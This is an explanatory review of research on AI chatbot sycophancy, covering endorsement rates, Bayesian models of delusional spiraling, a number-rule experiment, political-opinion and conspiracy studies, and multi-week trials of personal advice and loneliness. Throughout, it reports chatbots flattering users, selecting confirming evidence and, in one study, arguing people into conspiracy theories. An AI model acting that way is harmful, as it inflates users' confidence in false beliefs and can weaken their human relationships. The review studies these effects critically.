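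For the potentially harmful acts, the change went the other way. GPT-5 openly endorsed the act in about 4% of all its answers, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. The official endorsement rate shows a much smaller improvement, from 67% to 57%, because GPT-5 also openly criticised users less often. GPT-5's answers to 92% of the sentences were implicit, neutral or irrelevant. Some of these may have been careful refusals to judge, while others may have helped the user go ahead without comment.

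The researchers also checked whether their agreeable chatbot was unrealistically flattering. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversations from the live experiment, stopping just before each of the chatbot's replies, and measured how often the models' replies endorsed the user. The rates were much closer to the agreeable chatbot's than to the disapproving one's. People in 2025 could therefore get this kind of agreement without a specially instructed chatbot.

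Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by the AI developer Anthropic of tens of thousands of real conversations, which found that sycophantic behaviour was most frequent in relationship advice. Unlike the single messages in Cheng and colleagues' tests, these conversations include users pushing back when the chatbot disagrees. But an analysis of conversations can't show what users would have done after a less agreeable answer.

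The 2025 rates may be too high or too low for the models people use at the end of 2026. Cheng and colleagues have made their three datasets public, so repeating the measurement is fairly easy. For newer models, it would be worth publishing all four groups of answers alongside the endorsement rate, because the rate can fall when a model criticises users more, praises them less or changes how often it takes a position.

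## How agreement raises confidence in false beliefs

People bring chatbots hunches about how the world works, such as that films are getting longer. A chatbot can mislead them simply by offering true examples that fit the hunch.

Batista and Griffiths describe how agreement could raise confidence in a false belief. The user states a hypothesis, the chatbot returns examples that fit it, and the user treats them as independent evidence. This can happen to users who are neither vain nor careless. They only have to assume that the examples are a fair sample of the world, when the chatbot generated them to match what they had just written.

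### Two updates by hand

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. For a hypothesis h and some data d:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

P(h) is how probable the person thought the hypothesis was before seeing the data, and P(h | d) is how probable they should think it is afterwards. P(d | h) is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. P(d) is the overall probability of the data, the sum of P(d | h) × P(h) over every hypothesis.

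Suppose a woman sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind them. She considers two rules, "even numbers going up in twos" and "any three even numbers", and gives each a 50% chance. The second rule is the true one. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that half the sequences it produces go up in twos and the other half, such as 2-8-14, do not.

She tells the chatbot that she thinks the numbers go up in twos, and it offers 8-10-12. Her guess would always produce a sequence like that, so her belief in it becomes:

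(1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.67

She repeats her guess and the chatbot offers 20-22-24:

(1 × 0.67) / (1 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.33) = 0.80

She is now 80% sure of the wrong rule, even though her arithmetic was correct and both sequences obeyed the true rule. After ten such examples, she would be 99.9% sure.

An unbiased chatbot would ignore her guess and draw sequences from the true rule. Half of them would not go up in twos, and any one of those would disprove her guess. She would have a 75% chance of seeing one within two examples.

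### Why the average belief does not change

Now suppose that many people start out split 50–50 between the two rules. Batista and Griffiths assume that people state a hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it, so half of them tell the chatbot "up in twos" and half tell it "any even numbers". The chatbot always gives the first half a sequence that goes up in twos, and gives the other half one 50% of the time. In total, 75% of people see such a sequence and raise their belief in "up in twos" to 0.67. The other 25% see something else and drop to zero. The average is the same as at the start:

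0.75 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.50

The general proof has four steps:

1. A user states hypothesis h* with probability P(h*), and the chatbot replies with data d with probability P(d | h*). Across all users, d therefore appears with probability Σ P(d | h*) × P(h*), summed over the hypotheses.
2. This sum is the same as P(d), the denominator in Bayes' rule.
3. The average belief in h after the reply is the sum, over all possible data, of P(d) × [P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)].
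4. P(d) cancels, which leaves the sum of P(d | h) × P(h). The probabilities of all possible data under h add up to 1, so the result is P(h), the belief that users started with.

The true rule does not appear in this calculation, so the conversations cannot bring users closer to it on average. The same holds for every later round.

Individual users' beliefs do change, because the chatbot keeps giving them examples chosen to fit what they think. In the two-rule example, nearly everyone eventually becomes almost certain of one rule, but about half of them choose the wrong one. With an unbiased chatbot, they would all settle on the right rule.

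The proof depends on people stating hypotheses in proportion to how strongly they believe them. If they always stated the hypothesis they thought most likely, the average belief would move towards that hypothesis rather than towards the truth.

### The number-rule game

Batista and Griffiths tested the theory with a version of a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Each of their 557 participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence in the guess. GPT-5.1-Chat then gave them two more sequences, and they guessed and rated their confidence again after each. The true rule was that all three numbers are even.

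| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed even-number sequences from a random list, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Showed sequences that broke the guess (2-8-14 after "increases by 2") | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Showed sequences that fitted the guess (8-10-12 after "increases by 2") | 8.4% |
| Ran the game with no other instructions (the default model) | 5.9% |

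People who saw the random sequences, which correspond to the unbiased chatbot in the theory, found the rule most often, at five times the rate of people who used the default model. This difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, although it was not one of the preregistered comparisons.

The preregistered comparisons of discovery rates give weaker support. Confirming sequences led to fewer discoveries than disconfirming ones, but the difference of 5.7 percentage points could be due to chance (p = 0.143). The discovery rate was 8.2 points lower with the default model than with disconfirming sequences, but this difference was significant only on the planned one-sided test (p = 0.043).

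Average confidence rose between the first and last guess by 9.5 points out of 100 with confirming sequences and by 5.4 with the default model. It fell by 20.6 points with disconfirming sequences and by 56.8 with random ones. Even among people who never found the rule, confirming sequences raised confidence by 10.5 points, while disconfirming ones lowered it by 15.8.

The uneven dropout does not explain this pattern. The random-sequence group lost the most people, but its average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points if everyone who dropped out had kept the same confidence.

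Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default model behaved indistinguishably from one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Their test counted discovery rates as equivalent if they were within 11.9 points of each other, a margin larger than either group's discovery rate. A safer conclusion is that the default model did no better than the confirming one.

Two features of the game also suited the theory. The obvious guess, "increases by 2", is narrower than the true rule, so a chatbot could keep confirming it with valid sequences indefinitely. Participants also had no other source of evidence, whereas someone who wonders whether films are getting longer can look up their running times.

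### Political opinions

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied opinions that people already held. They ran three experiments with 3,285 Americans. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in detail in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 people had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot affirmed one group's views on gun control, questioned another group's, and had no special instructions for a third. A control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

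Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that talking to a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain. Talking to a disagreeable chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group, and also reduced certainty. These changes are small, but they followed a single short conversation.

GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase the extremity of users' views, though the researchers had predicted it would. The main effects therefore show what a deliberately sycophantic chatbot can do, but the ordinary product may not have had the same effects in 2025.

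The third experiment used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to separate the effects of facts from those of validation. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the participant's view, while others only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots gave facts, people's views became more extreme with the sycophantic version than with the disagreeable one. When they gave no facts, the effects of the two versions did not detectably differ. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

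This fits Batista and Griffiths's theory that a chatbot's choice of evidence can raise confidence in a false belief without flattery. In their game, too, praise did not appear to make people less likely to find the rule. The group that received praise found it somewhat more often than the default group, though that difference could be due to chance. If a developer removed a chatbot's compliments but left it choosing one-sided facts, it might be just as misleading.

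People also viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, and they preferred the sycophantic ones. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, they rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The experiments show that one-sided facts can make people surer of a view they already hold, but not that people came to believe anything false, because opinions about gun control have no correct answer.

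### An ideal reasoner in a long conversation

Newspapers have reported cases in which people became convinced of extraordinary things after weeks of talking to a chatbot. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly by simulating conversations between a chatbot and a user who updates every belief by Bayes' rule.

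The simulated user wants to know whether something is true, for example whether vaccines are safe, and starts out 50% confident that it is. In each round she voices an opinion, chosen with a probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot privately draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. In some replies it reports one of them at random. In the others it makes whatever claim best supports the opinion she voiced, inventing one if necessary. The level of sycophancy, π, is the share of replies of this second kind. The user assumes that every reply is an honest, randomly chosen fact.

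Chandra and colleagues counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. Each fact against the truth multiplies the odds of the falsehood by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), so the user reaches 99% when the facts against the truth outnumber those for it by 12 (99% certainty means odds of 99 to 1, and 1.5 to the power of 12 is about 130). With an honest chatbot, fewer than 1% of conversations become catastrophic spirals.

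The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with an honest chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users ended up convinced of the falsehood, because the chatbot invented support for whichever opinion they happened to voice first. A chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals at every level.

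Requiring the chatbot to tell the truth reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which of the two facts to report. If the user voices the false opinion, a sycophantic chatbot can support it with a true fact unless both facts point to the truth. The chance that at least one fact supports the false opinion is 1 − (0.6 × 0.6), or 64%, compared with 40% for a fact picked at random. The user would then see more evidence for the falsehood than against it, even though most of the facts point to the truth.

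The model leaves out much of what might protect a real person. The simulated user never talks to a friend, reads a newspaper or gets bored. She also starts out giving the false belief a 50% chance of being true, while most people would give an outlandish idea a much lower chance. Chandra and colleagues note that starting closer to the truth makes spirals rarer.

It is also unclear how sycophantic real chatbots are on this measure. The researchers roughly estimate π at 50% to 70%, based on a 2025 test by Fanous and colleagues, but that test instead measured how often models changed their answers when users objected. Iyer explains that its total includes cases where the user was right and the model correctly gave way. According to Batista and Griffiths, models dropped a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases.

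The simulation by Chandra and colleagues shows that good reasoning is not enough if someone is wrong about how the chatbot chooses its evidence. They treat the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist. But real people can be more resistant, for instance by being stubborn, and someone who ignored the chatbot completely could not spiral in this way.

### Does it help to know about the bias?

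Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and exactly how it picks its replies. She doesn't know how often it is sycophantic, so she estimates that rate, π, from the conversation while working out what is true.

This knowledge made spirals much rarer at every level of sycophancy, though they were still significantly more common than with an honest chatbot when π was between 10% and 50%. At higher levels the risk fell again, because she could easily detect constant agreement and stopped trusting the replies.

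By Bayes' rule, the remaining risk has to be small. When someone with a correct model of the chatbot is 99% sure of something, she is wrong at most about 1% of the time. She can therefore become 99% sure of the falsehood in at most about one in 99 conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers equally likely. A small risk could still affect many people, since more than a billion use AI.

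A chatbot that selected true facts was more dangerous to the informed user than one that invented claims. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because selection leaves fewer statistical traces for the user to detect.

A real warning label would give people much less information than this user has. Chandra and colleagues also cite studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it.

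### Agreeable advice that still informs

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, take a more optimistic view. In their model, people who expect a chatbot to favor their views can discount its agreement, as they might discount praise in an advertisement. Sycophancy then distorts decisions only if it is stronger than people expect.

In March 2026, about 1,500 Americans took part in an experiment on the effects of sycophancy. It covered 30 kinds of decision, from estimating a tax bill to choosing how much money to share with a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. They then either decided immediately or talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for two and a half to four minutes before deciding. One version of the chatbot imitated the style of ordinary consumer products, and another had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning.

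The ordinary version of the chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet the conversations brought participants who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would push participants further apart.

The more sycophantic version brought people together less, so sycophancy did affect them. But even people who talked to this version did not end up detectably further apart than people who had no conversation.

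On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. It also made them more confident, both on these tasks and on those without a correct answer. Higher confidence after talking to an agreeable chatbot is therefore not necessarily a sign of harm, although in the number-rule game people became more confident without learning anything useful.

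The two experiments' results probably differ because the chatbots gave people different kinds of information. In the number-rule game, the chatbot's sequences were the only new evidence, and a sequence that fitted a person's guess gave almost no information about whether the guess was right. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the chatbot could explain the problem, and more than a third of the considerations it raised went against the user's leaning. The views of people with opposite leanings moved closer together when the chatbot raised more opposing arguments and gave more objective facts.

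Some evidence also suggests that people learn to take sycophancy into account. Participants who used AI at least weekly showed more convergence than those who used it less. But the study did not assign how often people used AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the more sycophantic version of the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This is compatible with Rathje and colleagues' results, because their participants chose between a chatbot that agreed with them and one that challenged them. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models. Their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and they found no sign that models were becoming more sycophantic over time.

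The experiment is good evidence about short conversations on everyday decisions, but weaker evidence about the spirals that Chandra and colleagues simulated, which need many rounds to develop. Participants also had little attachment to their initial leanings, unlike someone who has spent weeks working on a theory with a chatbot's encouragement.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

If the choice of facts matters most, a chatbot that presents facts against a false belief should weaken it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found this effect in 2024 with GPT-4 Turbo. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and the chatbot argued against those reasons. Their belief fell substantially (d = 0.79 and 1.15 in the two experiments), and the drop lasted at least two months. Many researchers had assumed that brief corrections could do little to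 change committed believers' minds.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, investigated why it worked. They ran two new experiments with 2,193 people, removing or changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and immediately after the conversation. The average starting rating was about 81.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
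|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | |
| Original method | 10.9 points |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI persuades without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |
| **GPT-5.2** | |
| Original method | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

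Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that made a clear difference. The chatbot still told people their theory was false, but without evidence this had little effect. The GPT-4 experiment could reliably detect only large differences between versions, of about six or seven points, so some of the other features may matter a little.

A single message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation, which suggests that people were responding mostly to the evidence rather than to the experience of talking with an AI. Trust in AI increased the effect, but people with low trust also changed their minds. Costello and colleagues suggest that a human with the same facts could do about as well, though few people know the facts about every theory they might encounter.

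Most believers kept their theory. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, 23.1% of those who began on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side after a full conversation, compared with 1.5% after an unrelated chat. The average belief was still 65.9.

Conspiracy theories about recent events are a harder test, because investigators have had little time to establish the facts. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports experiments in which a chatbot also reduced belief in these theories, including ones about the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk. The researchers suggest that because the evidence for a new theory is also thin, appeals to critical thinking and humility may be enough to reduce belief in it.

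It is less clear whether people became more sceptical of conspiracy theories in general. The conversations about Kirk did not make people less likely to suspect a conspiracy behind a later mass shooting. Their belief in other popular theories fell by 3.3 points, but the estimated fall shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.

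The same methods can also spread false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants talked to an AI that argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. Those whose AI argued for the theory rated its arguments more highly (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) and thought it had given them more new information. Their trust in AI also increased more, possibly because participants had chosen theories they already found partly credible, so the AI that promoted the theory was agreeing with them.

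## Three weeks of personal advice from AI

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister may return the next week to ask about her job. In between, her friends may give her a different view, or she may stop asking them. Ibrahim and colleagues ran five preregistered studies of how a sycophantic chatbot affects people's closest relationships, with 3,075 participants in the United States. The experiments ran between January and April 2026, and every chatbot used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

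The researchers made three chatbots from this one model:

- The sycophantic chatbot agreed with users and supported their reasoning.
- The neutral chatbot presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.
- The challenging chatbot questioned users' views and offered counterarguments. It had the neutral chatbot's instructions plus a hidden exchange in which the user appeared to ask it to point out flaws in their reasoning.

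### What people want from friends and from AI

In Study 1, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important four kinds of support would be when they talked it over. Some rated the support they would want from someone close to them, and others the support they would want from an AI chatbot. In Study 2, 391 people discussed their situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot and rated the support they had received.

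| Kind of support | Study 1: wanted more from a close person than from AI (d) | Study 2: sycophantic chatbot rated above neutral (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (clarity about next steps) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information (practical advice, new perspectives) | no detectable difference | no detectable difference |

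The sycophantic chatbot therefore gave more of the kind of support that people mainly want from friends and family, but its practical advice seemed no better. The result for esteem is partly due to the design, because the researchers had removed validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies, which may also have removed some sympathy. Neither study compared talking to the chatbot with talking to a real friend, so they don't show that it supported people as well as a friend would have.

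In Study 3, 592 participants each named the friend, partner or relative they would normally ask about their situation, then discussed the situation with one of the same two chatbots. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18). The difference is small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one from the sycophantic group would expect more effort about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbot made no difference. The researchers didn't check whether participants later talked to the person they had named, or how hard it was.

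### Twelve conversations

Study 4 lasted three weeks and included 1,364 people, recruited to match the US population on age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the three chatbots or to a group with no AI. People in the chatbot groups had four conversations a week, each on a subject they picked from a list of 16 that included relationships, career decisions and personal habits. Each conversation lasted 7 to 20 turns, and the chatbot had no memory of earlier ones. The no-AI group only filled in surveys at the start and end.

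The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group. The researchers had named four main outcomes in advance.

| Measure | Sycophantic compared with neutral | Main outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close others over AI as a source of personal advice | 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale | yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | no detectable difference | yes |
| Intellectual humility (accepting that one may be wrong) | no detectable difference (d = 0.01) | yes |
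| Rating oneself above the average person | no detectable difference (d = 0.09) | yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | no |
| Time spent with other people | no detectable difference (d = −0.05) | no |

Only one of the four main outcomes changed. People who used the sycophantic chatbot still leaned towards asking friends and family for advice, but by a smaller margin, and by the end they were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. The result for social satisfaction has attracted more attention, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers registered that outcome as exploratory.

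People didn't become less humble or see less of others. But when the researchers analyzed the conversations, they found that the sycophantic chatbot's advice focused more on the user and less on other people than the other two chatbots' advice did.

In their ratings of each conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot consistently felt more understood than the other groups, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. They were more certain of their views than people who used the challenging chatbot, but not detectably more than those who used the neutral one. This fits the suspicion that the disapproving chatbot produced much of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts.

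Of these ratings, only feeling understood rose over the three weeks. It also rose in the neutral group, but more slowly, even though neither chatbot could remember the user. A five-day Google DeepMind trial, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), suggests that familiarity may be part of the reason. In the trial, 992 people discussed relationships every day with a chatbot that remembered their earlier conversations, one that had a profile of them from a survey, or one with neither. How competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed depended more on repeated use than on what it knew about the person.

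### Less satisfied than whom?

The 5.70 comes from people who talked to the neutral chatbot just as often, so the comparison doesn't show whether using AI made people less satisfied with their real-life interactions than not using it. The sycophantic chatbot may have lowered satisfaction, or the neutral one may have raised it, for instance by helping people see a friend's side of an argument. Techno Sapiens' *New study*, a newsletter post about the research, reports that people "in the AI condition" felt less satisfied, which a reader would take as a comparison with people who didn't use AI.

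Comparison with the no-AI group can't settle this, because the satisfaction question appears to have been in the regular surveys, which only the chatbot groups took. Chatbot users did show a small improvement in well-being relative to the no-AI group, which Ibrahim and colleagues call suggestive, and the three chatbots did not differ on emotional well-being. The no-AI group had nothing to do between surveys, so the improvement could come from setting aside time to think about one's problems, and keeping a diary might work equally well.

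Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group met more people in person, spent more time socialising and felt less lonely. Most of them had used AI mainly for productivity, and some described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. An assistant may therefore replace some questions to colleagues even if it never flatters anyone. Study 4 could have missed such an effect on social time because all the groups it compared were using a chatbot.

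### How the researchers explain the results

Ibrahim and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Suppose the sycophantic chatbot makes people feel 0.5 points more understood than the neutral one does, and that, among people using the same chatbot, each extra point of feeling understood goes with a 0.44-point stronger inclination to ask AI for advice. Multiplying the two gives 0.22 points, which is how much of the sycophantic chatbot's effect on that inclination may pass through feeling understood.

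The researchers estimated that this route accounted for 0.22 points, or 59%, of the 0.37-point difference in where people would turn for advice. They estimated 48% for finding the conversations helpful and 34% for being in a better mood. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the routes overlap. Someone who feels understood, for example, will usually find the conversation helpful too. Greater certainty did not explain the difference.

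Part of the effect on social satisfaction came through the gap between how understood people felt by other people and by the AI. Other people were ahead by 0.56 points in the neutral group but only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. This narrower gap accounted for 0.079 of the 0.19-point difference in satisfaction, or 41%. Feeling understood by the AI did not explain the difference by itself. The researchers conclude that people were comparing their friends with the chatbot, and that a chatbot that is always understanding may "raise the bar" for human relationships.

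This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the chatbots had different effects. Random assignment establishes that the sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap, but not that a narrower gap makes people less satisfied. Someone whose friends were distant that month would feel less understood by people and less satisfied with her social life, whichever chatbot she used. That would link the gap to satisfaction even if nobody compared a friend with a chatbot. It could also explain why the gap predicted satisfaction but feeling understood by the AI did not, since only the gap includes how people felt about their friends.

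After the researchers adjusted for the gap, the difference in satisfaction was no longer statistically significant. But it was still about 0.11 points, more than half of the original, so most of the difference remains unexplained.

### How much do effects this small matter?

A difference of 0.19 points is equivalent to 19 in every 100 people answering one point lower on the seven-point scale and the rest giving the same answers as before. Both groups were, on average, fairly satisfied with their social lives.

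The paper reports a d of 0.26 for satisfaction and 0.33 for the change in where people would seek advice. Both look too high by the usual definition of d. With about 340 people per group, an ordinary d of 0.33 would give a p-value far below 0.001, but the reported value is 0.034 after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers may have divided by a narrower measure of spread, such as how much each person's answers varied from week to week, instead of how much people differed from one another. The p-values imply an ordinary d of roughly 0.2 for both results. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time.

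An effect of this size would be hard for any one user to notice, but it could still matter across the large number of people who use chatbots, particularly if it grows. Three weeks is too short to tell whether it grows, levels off or fades with the novelty. It is also too short to show whether people who are slightly less satisfied with their friends eventually call them less often, which would be a more serious harm than a lower survey rating.

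Everyday use may have larger effects than the study found, because commercial chatbots can remember their users and some people talk to them far more than four times a week. But the study's design may also have inflated the effects. The researchers paid participants to discuss personal problems on a schedule, which many would not have chosen to do, and repeatedly asked them how the chatbot compared with their friends. Someone who never makes that comparison might not become less satisfied.

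The effects on the main outcomes were not detectably larger among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. Ibrahim and colleagues take this as a sign that sycophancy can affect typical users as well as vulnerable ones. But detecting a difference between subgroups usually requires many more people than detecting an average effect, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

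### Which chatbot do people choose?

In Study 5, 500 people described a personal situation and briefly discussed it with each of the three chatbots, in random order and labelled only as models A, B and C. They then chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33.3% expected from random choice. The published test result implies that about 25% and 20% chose the other two.

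People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say that it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that its advice was the most objective. People seem to have known roughly how the chatbots differed, and many preferred to feel understood.

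This is a fairer test of people's preferences than Cheng and colleagues' experiments, in which the alternative to approval was disapproval. Its main weakness is that it didn't include an ordinary commercial chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot above an especially sycophantic one, so people may like more agreement than a strictly neutral chatbot gives but less than a developer could make it give. Participants in this test also had only three turns with each chatbot, which gave them little time to tire of agreement.

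Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose a chatbot's style is unlikely to protect them enough, and that developers will have to make the models less sycophantic. In the choice study, more than half of the participants picked the sycophantic version over the alternatives, which supports the first conclusion. But 45% didn't, so offering a choice could still help a large minority. The researchers did not warn participants about possible effects on their relationships before they chose, and note that such warnings still need testing.

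### Do people act on the advice?

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied whether people did what a chatbot suggested after a single conversation. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

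By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, 59.5% also said this, because GPT-4o gives advice about hobbies too. Participants were somewhat more likely to follow advice from a version that had their personal details and questionnaire answers (77.7%) than from one without them (73.6%). Instructing the chatbot to be more cautious or to give more actionable advice made no detectable difference.

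The 75.6% figure is a weak measure of the chatbot's influence. It relies on self-reports, and someone who was already planning to see a doctor or update her CV could truthfully report following advice to do so. The comparison with the hobby group doesn't solve this, since the two groups received different kinds of advice. No group received similar advice from a person or thought about the same problem alone.

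An experiment with money at stake found less influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery win between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to a human adviser's, but neither kind of advice changed their decisions. The AI had no instructions on which way to argue, so it may have encouraged some people to give and others to keep the money, with little effect on the average split.

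Luettgau and colleagues were more concerned that people followed consequential advice about as often as trivial advice. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the chatbot's suggestion. Whether that is worrying depends on the advice, because a chatbot is most likely to recommend something sensible, such as seeing a doctor, when the problem is severe. The advice in this study was mostly safe. A filter checked every message and replaced any that seemed harmful, and on later review 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful message.

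### Did they feel better?

The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and related subjects into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed hobbies. The researchers write in the paper's summary that advice temporarily reduced well-being, but in the discussion section they write that talking about hobbies temporarily raised well-being, which could explain the difference equally well. After two to three weeks, the two groups' scores were indistinguishable.

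People who had followed the advice felt better at the follow-up than people who had not. This pattern was at least as strong among people who discussed their hobbies as among those who discussed personal problems, so it does not show that the advice on personal problems worked. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better, or people who report one good thing in a survey may tend to report another.

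The title's claim that the advice "does not improve their well-being" therefore means only that personal advice did no more for well-being than a pleasant chat about hobbies. Without a group that had no conversation, the study can't show whether both chats helped a little or neither did. Both may have helped, since AI users in the three-week American study did slightly better than the no-AI group.

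An average can stay the same even if a few people get much worse, so Luettgau and colleagues also counted how many participants moved from below to above the standard cut-off on short questionnaires for depression and anxiety. About 6% to 8% did, and their symptoms worsened by more than measurement error would probably explain. The rate was much the same among people who had talked about their hobbies. Without that control group, the result could have looked like evidence that personal advice from a chatbot harms about one user in fourteen.

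## Loneliness and emotional dependence over weeks of use

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial that measured loneliness and emotional dependence in 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The trial used GPT-4o, including the voice mode OpenAI released in 2024.

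The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three modes and one of three kinds of conversation, which made nine groups of about 109. The modes were text, a neutral voice with a professional and distant manner, and an engaging voice with a livelier one. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion paper by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), gives examples of the prompts. People in the personal groups got daily prompts such as "Help me reflect on my most treasured memory", while people in the non-personal groups got prompts on subjects such as budgeting. The open-ended groups could talk about anything. Everyone had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

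The trial had four outcomes, each an average of several questionnaire items:

| Outcome | What participants answered | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | How often they feel, for example, "I lack companionship" | 1 to 4 |
| Socialisation | How many friends they see or hear from at least once a month, for example | 0 to 5 |
| Emotional dependence | Whether they feel a need for the chatbot and distress without it | 1 to 5 |
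| Problematic use | Whether they show signs of compulsive use, such as losing control over it | 1 to 5 |

The socialisation scale mostly measures how many people someone has in their life, so a person who began seeing the same three friends every fortnight instead of every week might give the same answers.

### The mode and topic made no detectable difference

A later version of the paper, retitled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports that neither the mode nor the kind of conversation significantly affected any of the four outcomes. With about 327 people per mode, the trial had roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.22, before any correction for testing several outcomes. Large differences between the modes are therefore unlikely, but the trial could have missed small ones.

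The March 2025 abstract was quite different. In it, Fang and colleagues reported that the voice modes at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage shrank among heavy users. They also reported that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower dependence. The companion paper still contains these earlier results, so people still cite them.

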